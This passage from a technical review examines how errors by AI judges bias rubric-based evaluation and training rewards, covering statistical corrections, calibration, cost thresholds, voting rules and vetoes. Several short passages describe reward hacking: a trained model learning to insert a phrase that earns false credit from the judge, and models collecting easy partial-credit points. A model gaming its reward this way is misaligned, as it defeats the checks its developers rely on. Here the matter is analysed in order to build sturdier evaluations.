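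Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a fixed number of calibration labels between met and unmet cases. Their method starts with a small pilot, such as 10 of each, then gives more labels to whichever group contributes more uncertainty. In the dangerous-dose example, minimizing the formula above would require about 11 clean answers per violation, because most answers are clean and small errors in specificity matter most. This split would narrow the interval only to about ± 0.11 and would leave very few violations for measuring recall. A calibration set designed to correct the average is therefore poorly suited to measuring how often the judge misses a danger.

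In one illustration, Lee and colleagues find that about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 0.1. That case is unusually favorable because the corrected rate is exactly zero, which cuts off the lower half of the interval. With the same judge and a judged rate of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the formula gives a width of about 0.21.

### When human labels alone are better

Physicians could instead label a random sample of answers and ignore the judge. In the dangerous-dose example, they could estimate the 5% rate to within 2 percentage points with about 460 such labels. The Rogan-Gladen correction would need about 5,800 labels for the same precision, even with the best split. For "advises urgent care", the two methods are about equally precise.

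Lee and colleagues derive when the corrected judge has the advantage. If its two error rates are equal, it has no advantage at any true rate unless J is above 0.71. By the same formula, J must be at least 0.92 when the true rate is 5%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbot answers, was accurate enough to have the advantage. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark, so the advantage depends on the task as well as the judge.

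Other estimators use the same labels more efficiently. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare several, including PPI++, a form of "prediction-powered inference". PPI++ starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judged rate in the other answers - judged rate in the sample)

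The factor λ is larger when the judge's verdicts predict the human labels well. Suppose physicians find that 76% of the answers in a sample meet a criterion. The judge marks the criterion as met in 78% of those answers and in 80% of the other answers. With λ = 0.72, the estimate is 0.76 + 0.72 × 0.02, or about 0.77. If the judge is uninformative, λ falls to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction divides by a number close to zero.

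In simulations with recall and specificity both at 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about 10 times as wide as those from PPI++. On real Chatbot Arena votes, Chen and colleagues found average widths of 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan-Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++ and two similar methods. Because the rate must lie between 0 and 1, an interval 0.96 wide excludes almost none of the possible values.

However, PPI++ cannot make a weak judge informative. With unlimited judged answers, its formula implies that the judge would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 47% for "advises urgent care", but by only about 7% for the dangerous dose.

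The main reason to prefer the older Rogan-Gladen correction is that it can reuse a calibration set whose share of met cases differs from that of the data being graded. Lee and colleagues simulated a true rate of 50% and varied the rate in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. The Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, while the method behind PPI++ did not. This matters when researchers have deliberately added violations to a calibration set. But the Rogan-Gladen estimate becomes biased if the judge's recall or specificity differs between the two sets.

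### Corrected rates below zero

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the Rogan-Gladen correction can produce impossible error rates. The study asked four language models to recommend items from three catalogs, and an AI judge decided whether each item was really in the catalog. For MovieLens, a film catalog, the judge marked 0.6% to 2.7% of recommendations as missing from the catalog, depending on the model. After the correction, three of the four models had negative rates.

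The published figures suggest that the negative rates came from the estimated false alarm rate, though Ravikumar attributes them to the calibration set having only 3 film titles from outside the catalog. The figures imply that the set also had 40 titles from inside the catalog and that the judge wrongly rejected one of them. This gives a false alarm rate of 2.5%, which is higher than the judged rate for three of the models. More outside titles would have improved the estimate of recall, but they could not have made the negative rates positive. The study needed more inside titles, since the 95% interval for 1 error in 40 runs from about 0.4% to 13%.

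Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this when estimating how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points. Its judge wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so any judged rate below 3.2% becomes zero. Readers can easily mistake such a zero for evidence that violations are absent. Averaging these estimates over many criteria also biases the result upward, because the negative estimates would have offset some of the overestimates.

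The formula fails if the judge never flags anything, as happened in one batch of the food and drink orders that Zhang and colleagues studied. Recall is then 0 and specificity is 1, so the correction becomes 0/0 and the true rate can't be inferred from the judged rate.

### Comparing two models with one calibration set

Labeling is expensive, so a developer may measure the judge's error rates on one model's answers and use them to correct another model's scores. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can make a comparison worse. The correction uses the same recall and specificity for both models, so it divides the judged difference between them by J. When J is positive, this can widen the gap on a criterion but cannot change which model is ahead, so if the judge scored the wrong model higher, the correction exaggerates that error.

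The size of the error depends on how differently the judge treats the two models. Suppose the calibration set comes from model B. The error in model A's corrected rate is then

(*x* × (recall for A - recall for B) + (1 - *x*) × (false "met" rate for A - false "met" rate for B)) / J for B

where *x* is A's true rate and the false "met" rate is 1 - specificity.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Judges saw a model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the right choice. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's lead over Qwen 2.5 7B in percentage points. The shared calibration set contained only Qwen's answers.

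| | Biology, judged by Mistral Large | Biology, judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | -12.7 | -11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | -33.0 | -21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | -0.2 | -6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With Mistral Large as judge, recall was 0.99 for Qwen's reasoning and 0.75 for Gemma's. The formula above gives a resulting error of about -46 points in Gemma's score, close to the actual error of -52. Both intervals for the shared correction excluded zero, so they looked like strong evidence for the wrong conclusion. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections avoided this misleading result, but with Mistral Large the interval was wide, from -63.5 to +52.8 points. The PPI++ estimate had the right direction but overstated the gap.

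Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with its interval. A large difference is a clear sign that the models should not share a correction, but a small one does not prove that sharing is safe. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, and the two models were practically tied. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 or 5.7 points behind, depending on the judge, with intervals that excluded zero. Self-preference, described earlier, is one reason a judge's error rates may differ between models.

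Separate calibration sets have to be large enough to give a precise correction. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected scores on two versions of an interactive test separately, with 48 labeled cases for each. The interval for the difference between the versions included zero, and the study concluded that the correction could not support a precise headline result. It also allowed for uncertainty when the judge made no errors of one kind in the calibration set, since the judge could still make such errors on other cases.

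### Correcting rewards during training

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, apply similar corrections to training with rewards of 1 and 0. Their "backward" correction needs both error rates:

corrected reward = (reward - false credit rate) / (1 - false credit rate - false penalty rate)

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula applied to one answer at a time. With 10% false credit and 20% false penalties, a reward of 1 becomes 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes -0.1/0.7 = -0.14. Right answers then average 0.8 × 1.29 - 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and wrong answers average 0.1 × 1.29 - 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, as they would with a perfect checker. But if J is small, dividing by it makes individual rewards very large and training unstable.

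The "forward" correction needs only the false penalty rate, which is 0.2 here. It weights the training update by that rate for rewarded answers and by that rate minus 1 (-0.8) for unrewarded ones. Right answers receive an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 - 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong answers receive 0.1 × 0.2 - 0.9 × 0.8 = -0.7. On average, the update makes wrong answers less likely, which makes right answers more likely. The expected update has the correct direction and J times the correct size.

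Both corrections only shift or rescale the rewards, so the normalization in ordinary group-relative training would cancel them. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly in the update. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) instead adjusts for how errors change the standard deviation, and reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

Cai and colleagues estimated the false penalty rate during training by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

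| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | With rechecking | With rechecking and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction improved on the rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. In a separate test, the researchers added a false credit rate of 20% and a false penalty rate of 5% or 45%, depending on the answer's format. Without correction, accuracy fell to 17.6, below the untrained model's 20.3. Accuracy reached 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward correction.

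It is unclear how much of these gains comes from knowing the error rates. The forward weights equal the uncorrected reward minus a constant, and in theory subtracting a constant does not change the expected direction of training. Cai and colleagues note that the constant can still matter in practice because batches are small and the size of updates is limited. The corrected runs also skipped the usual group normalization, and that change may have helped by itself.

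The method of estimating the false penalty rate also suits rule-based checkers better than rubric judges, because it assumes every accepted answer is right. Suppose a checker accepts 60 answers and, after rechecking, appears to have wrongly rejected 10 others. The estimated false penalty rate is 10/70, or 14%. If 20 of the accepted answers were wrong, only 50 answers would be right in total, and the true rate would be 10/50, or 20%.

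For a rubric, a developer could apply the backward correction to each criterion separately. The correction would not cancel out, because dividing each criterion by a different J changes the relative weights. In the earlier example where a harmful answer outranked a clean one, the -8 penalty had a J of 0.4 and the +5 criterion had a J of 0.9. Dividing by these values gives weights of -20 and +5.6, which restores the right order on average. But each false alarm would then lower a clean answer's score by 20 points. None of these training studies tests such a correction.

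### Individual verdicts and learned errors

A correction gives every "met" verdict on a criterion the same value, whether the verdict is right or wrong. For the dangerous-dose judge, each flagged answer counts as (1 - 0.1)/0.4 = 2.25 violations and each unflagged answer as -0.25. No single answer can have either number of violations, but the values average out correctly over many answers. If the judge misses a dangerous dose, that answer gets the same value as a safe answer the judge didn't flag, so a patient who reads it gets no warning from the correction.

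Errors that a model has learned to trigger cause a different problem, because their rates change as the model learns. The judge described earlier rewards any answer containing a certain phrase. If 5% of wrong answers contain the phrase when developers measure the error rates, the backward correction turns a reward of 1 into (1 - 0.05)/0.95, which is still 1. A wrong answer with the phrase therefore gets the same reward as a right answer, and training still favors using the phrase. Once every answer contains the phrase, J is zero and the correction is undefined because it divides by J.

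Cai and colleagues show that a bias remains whenever the checker's errors are correlated with features of the answer that training can change, and they recommend improving the checker in such cases. Their test with format-dependent errors is inconclusive because the false credit rate was the same for every format, so the model could not gain more false credit by changing format. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the forward correction failed when wrong labels matched the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. The review found that neither correction had been tested against false credit that a model can learn to trigger.

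## How can a judge be set to make the cheaper error?

A developer who knows how harmful each error is can set a probability threshold for each criterion, so that the judge gives the verdict with the lower expected harm. Prompts, voting rules, rewritten criteria and vetoes also change how often each error occurs, but less predictably. Reducing one kind of error usually causes more of the other or requires more computing or expert time.

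### A threshold based on costs

Suppose a judge estimates a probability *p* that an answer recommends a dangerous dose. Clearing the answer has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 - *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is cheaper when

*p* > false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as the other error, the threshold is 0.1. Doctors have long reasoned this way. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) cites work from 1959 and 1980 on why the same probability of disease can justify opposite actions.

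The example below shows what the lower threshold does to 1,000 answers.

| Judge's probability | Answers | Real violations | Clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 800 | 16 | 784 |
| 0.20 | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| 0.70 | 50 | 35 | 15 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the judge misses 46 violations and raises 15 false alarms. With a threshold of 0.1, it misses 16 and raises 135. The lower threshold therefore adds four false alarms for each miss it prevents, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than four times as harmful as a false alarm.

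Different criteria need different thresholds because their errors do different amounts of harm. For "advises emergency care", false credit is the dangerous error. If it is nine times as harmful as a false penalty, the judge should mark the criterion as met only when the probability that the answer meets it is above 0.9. A minor criterion such as "uses plain language" can keep a threshold of 0.5.

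### Where the probabilities come from

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the answers rated 0.20 contain a violation. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that a single fixed threshold requires less calibration, because the judge only has to place each case on the correct side of it. A developer who wants to be able to change how much each kind of error counts needs calibration over the whole range.

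*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) and *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) both report that language models tend to be overconfident as judges. If 15% of the answers given a 0.02 probability of a violation contained one, a threshold of 0.1 would clear answers that the judge should flag. *Calibrating LLM Judges* gets better calibration from linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes use about a tenth of the computation of the alternatives, but a developer needs access to the activations.

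Developers can also recalibrate a judge against expert labels, as long as they adjust for how common violations are in ordinary use. Suppose half of the labeled answers contain a violation, but only 5% of answers in ordinary use do. A 0.5 probability of a violation in the labeled set then corresponds to 0.05 in ordinary use, which is below the threshold of 0.1.

Another approach is to tell the judge how serious each error is and let it decide. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 software patches, half of which failed their tests. Four AI reviewers estimated each patch's probability of failure and decided whether to accept it. One prompt described the two errors as equally serious, and another described accepting a bad patch as ten times as serious as rejecting a good one. Under the second prompt, a reviewer should reject any patch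 whose probability of failure is above 1/11, or 0.091.

The costs should have changed only the decisions, but the probabilities changed too, by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. Most of this change was ordinary variation between repeated calls. The costs added 2 to 7 points, and for one of the four reviewers that increase could have been due to chance. Another reviewer often reported the threshold itself as its probability.

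Under the 10:1 prompt, the reviewers' decisions cost 1.4 to 3.7 times as much as rejecting every patch. Kudum and colleagues then applied the same threshold in code to the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt, which reduced the cost to between 1.0 and 1.1 times that of rejecting every patch. Asking for a probability without mentioning costs and applying the threshold afterwards is therefore better.

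Even so, this method accepted almost no patches and did no better than rejecting them all. A threshold cannot make up for a judge that is poor at telling good cases from bad. A judge with no information would report about 0.5 for these patches and reject them all. If violations occurred in 5% of answers, the same judge would report about 0.05 and flag nothing.

Another option is to send uncertain cases to experts. In the table above, physicians could read the 150 answers rated 0.20, which would avoid 120 false alarms without missing the 30 violations. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set an uncertainty limit. The judge searches the web for evidence when its uncertainty is above the limit, and leaves the case to a person if it is still unsure. With high confidence, this keeps the error rate among the judge's own verdicts below a chosen level. However, that rate combines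 both kinds of error, so, like pooled accuracy, it can look good even when the judge misses every rare violation.

### Strict and flexible prompts

Many judges return only a verdict, so developers try to adjust them through the prompt. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* tested two variants of its default prompt on a fifth of the RuVerBench cases. The strict version told the judge to mark a criterion as met only if the output satisfied it explicitly and completely. The flexible version told it to accept paraphrases and equivalent wording. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in points. The best judges of coding tasks are listed first.

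| Judge | Coding: strict | Coding: flexible | Research: strict | Research: flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | -9.2 | -2.5 | -4.0 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | -1.0 | -8.1 | -2.5 | -1.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | -4.6 | -4.1 | -2.9 | +2.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 | +1.0 | -0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | -5.6 | -2.6 | -2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | -5.2 | +0.4 | -0.7 |

On coding tasks, the strict prompt helped the three weaker judges and hurt the three stronger ones. Perhaps the weaker judges had been too generous and the stronger ones were already strict enough. The study can't confirm this, because balanced accuracy combines the two kinds of error.

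The large changes may also depend on a few verdicts. The coding subset had about 169 cases, of which only about 29 would be unmet if the proportion of unmet cases matched the full benchmark. The cases were spread over four equally weighted categories. In a category with four unmet cases, one changed verdict moves the overall score by about 3 points.

Strictness guards against false credit on positive criteria, but it makes a judge more likely to miss violations on negative ones. To avoid dangerous false credit, a developer would therefore use strict wording for severe positive criteria and inclusive wording for severe negative ones. RuVerBench doesn't test this combination, because its criteria describe requirements to satisfy.

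Changing the judge also changes how strict the grading is, sometimes by more than changing the prompt does. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 passed 63.5% of a set of statements about answers, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 41.7%. Gemini was the strictest here but permissive on RuVerBench, so a developer can't assume a model's strictness will carry over to a new task.

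### Batching and repeated votes

Grading one criterion per call uses many more input tokens because the judge has to read the whole output each time. For a coding record of average length in RuVerBench, grading ten criteria separately takes about 494,000 input tokens, compared with about 49,400 in a single call.

On research reports, putting two to four criteria in each call changed balanced accuracy by between -6.5 and +2.3 points. On coding tasks, every judge did worse once a call contained four or five criteria. Kimi K2.6 lost 20.0 points with two criteria per call and 31.3 with four. The larger drop would bring its usual score of about 84 close to chance. For long records, the computing saved by grouping criteria is therefore rarely worth the added errors.

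The researchers also had the same judge grade each case several times and took the majority verdict. Using three votes raised balanced accuracy by 0.4 to 3.3 points on coding and by at most 0.9 points on research. Most of the gain came within three to five votes.

More votes can also make a judge worse, because majority voting removes occasional slips but reinforces errors that the judge makes consistently. With nine votes, GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.6 points lower on coding than with one. On the criteria that it got wrong more than half the time, about a fifth of the total, it was right 10.5% of the time with one vote and 6.5% with a majority of three.

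### Majority or any single vote

The number of votes needed to flag an answer also determines which error is more common. Suppose a judge votes three times independently on a negative criterion, and each vote has a recall of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.05. If a majority is needed, recall is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.65, and the false alarm rate is 0.007. If one vote is enough, recall rises to 1 - 0.4³, or 0.94, but the false alarm rate rises to 1 - 0.95³, or 0.14.

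In 1,000 answers with 50 violations, the majority vote misses about 18 violations and raises 7 false alarms, while the single-vote rule misses about 3 and raises 135. The single-vote rule is better only if a miss does more than about nine times as much harm as a false alarm. On a positive criterion where false credit is dangerous, the equivalent rule requires all three judges to mark the criterion as met.

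Asking for a second opinion on only one kind of verdict takes less compute. *Checking the Checkers* describes TinyV, which consults a small model only when a rule-based checker rejects an answer. This improved training results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step, but it can correct only false penalties. To catch missed violations, a developer would have to recheck the answers that the judge cleared. In the example above, one vote clears about 920 answers and flags about 80, so rechecking the cleared answers takes about 12 times as much compute as rechecking the flagged ones.

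### Correlated votes

In practice, judges' votes are far from independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had judges repeatedly choose the better of two answers. On one difficult dataset, errors in repeated votes had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. A formula that included this correlation predicted the majority vote's accuracy to within 0.02. The table applies the formula to the three-vote example, assuming the same correlation for violations and clean answers.

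| Rule | | Independent | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Recall | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| | False alarm rate | 0.007 | 0.039 | 0.048 |
| Any single vote | Recall | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| | False alarm rate | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.073 |

At a correlation of 0.7, a majority of three is hardly better than one vote. The single-vote rule still raises both recall and false alarms, but by much less. It now beats the majority if a miss is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm, because the majority no longer removes most false alarms.

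Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with labels from 100 people per question. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that *k* correlated judges are worth is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* - 1) × correlation)

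which gives 2.2 for this panel. Its majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% if the errors had been independent and 71.8% for the best single judge. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap.

Stronger judges can make even more similar errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges on pairs of answers where the better one was known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. A panel of six frontier and five smaller open judges was equivalent to 3.8. The panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three strong models, because the added judges were weaker.

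*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) directly tested making rejection easier. Fourteen models checked AI feedback on students' faulty programs. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When four votes were enough to reject, the panel caught 30.9% and wrongly rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5% but wrongly rejected 16.2%. On Youden's J, the share of invalid feedback caught minus the share of valid feedback wrongly rejected, this one well-chosen judge did better than the panel of fourteen (0.37 against 0.26). Choosing the four-vote rule required human labels, and labeling the feedback from five of the models took about 200 hours.

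### Rewriting the criteria

Changing the criteria can prevent some errors. The most obvious change is to split compound criteria, since judges often give false credit to answers that meet only part of one. For example, "States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, diluting the blood" can become one criterion for the comparison and another for the dilution. Splitting makes each verdict easier but adds judge calls. It also gives partial credit to an answer that may be useless without the missing part.

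In training, partial credit lets a model earn the easy points without meeting the criterion that matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) therefore groups criteria into dimensions that earn points only if every criterion in the group is met. This leads to more false penalties. If a dimension has five criteria and the judge wrongly fails each one 5% of the time, a perfect answer would lose the whole dimension 23% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. The paper's judge instead gives one verdict per dimension, which keeps these errors from adding up but brings back the difficulty of judging a compound criterion.

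Developers can also rewrite a negative criterion to trigger more or less easily. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, do this during training while keeping each criterion's sign and weight. Their system rewrites a criterion to penalize subtler violations if every sampled answer avoids the fault, and to penalize only clear violations if every answer has it.

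With this method, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 46.9 on HealthBench, compared with 41.9 after ordinary rubric training. The method also changes how the model learns from good answers, so the gain may not come from rewriting the criteria. The method aims to keep criteria informative for training, which can conflict with safety. If a model always recommends dangerous doses, relaxing the criterion against them would remove the penalty from some of the answers that most need it. A rewritten criterion needs new expert labels, because the judge's error rates on the original may no longer apply.

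### Vetoes for severe violations

Several training rewards use a veto like the GAPS rule, which sets the whole score to zero for a dangerous recommendation. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by 1 if an answer respects every hard constraint and by 0 otherwise. *V-Rubrics* (2026) phrases each pitfall as something to avoid and removes the credit for positive criteria if an answer does not avoid one.

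In *HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, models often met 10 of the 11 criteria on a task and still scored 0 because the one they missed was critical to safety. In group-relative training, if every answer to a question scores 0, the model learns nothing from that question.

As with GAPS, a veto doesn't help when the judge misses a violation, and it makes false alarms more harmful, which may justify a higher threshold for flagging. *HealthCraft* limits the problem by making many of its critical criteria checkable in a log, such as whether the model ordered a treatment.

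Other designs use softer vetoes. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives a score of zero if an answer clearly fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so one borderline verdict cannot erase the score. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, penalizes only the dimension in which the violation occurred. This limits the damage from a false alarm, but it lets high scores on other dimensions offset a real violation.

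### Rewarding necessary and correct content

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that giving more weight to absence-based criteria barely helped when rubrics mostly rewarded added content. They instead propose a reward called FORK, which checks every sentence of an answer as well as every criterion.

FORK splits the answer into units of about one sentence. A grader decides which units help meet each criterion, and those units share one point of credit equally. A unit is "necessary" if its total credit reaches a threshold that the grader sets. The grader separately checks whether each unit is factually correct. The answer's precision is the share of its units that are both necessary and correct.

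This content precision describes the answer, whereas a judge's precision describes how many of its "met" verdicts are right. FORK combines content precision, *C*, with the usual rubric score, *R*. In the simplest version,

reward = 2*CR* / (*C* + *R*)

Suppose an answer has 10 sentences, 5 of them necessary and correct, and a rubric score of 0.40. Its reward under FORK is 0.44. Adding 10 more sentences, only one of them necessary and correct, raises the rubric score to 0.50 but lowers content precision to 0.30. The standard reward would be higher for the longer answer, while FORK's reward falls to 0.38.

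Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with several rewards, and GPT-5.4 compared the results with the untrained model's answers. The untrained model had a rubric score of 22.6% and a content precision of 46.6%.

| Reward | Rubric score | Content precision | Win rate over untrained model | Length relative to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 times |
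| Heavier absence-based criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 3.7 times |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 3.6 times |
| Overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 times |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 times |

The paper's headline improvement in win rate, from 10.6% to 68.0%, is FORK's gain over OnlineRubrics, which adds new criteria during training. The standard reward did worse still, at 3.1%. However, a simpler method, which rewards answers that a grader prefers to the untrained model's, achieved nearly the same win rate as FORK. FORK's clearer advantage over that method is its higher rubric score.

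The win rates were measured with the same instructions that Mahmoud and colleagues used, which favor short answers without errors over long ones with several errors. With different instructions, FORK's win rate was higher, at 84.8%, so its success does not depend on those instructions.

FORK scored 3.2 points lower on the rubric than the standard reward, although a version that gave the rubric slightly more weight closed this gap. FORK also needs much more grading. For an answer with 18 sentences and 12 criteria, the grader must check 216 sentence-criterion pairs, plus whether each sentence is factually correct. The grader's verdicts on necessity were only moderately reliable, correlating at 0.53 with the majority verdict of three frontier models.

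FORK has two weaknesses for safety. It counts a warning as unnecessary if no criterion mentions the risk, so training may remove such warnings. One dangerous sentence in a 20-sentence answer lowers content precision by at most 5 percentage points, so a severe violation still needs its own heavy penalty or veto.
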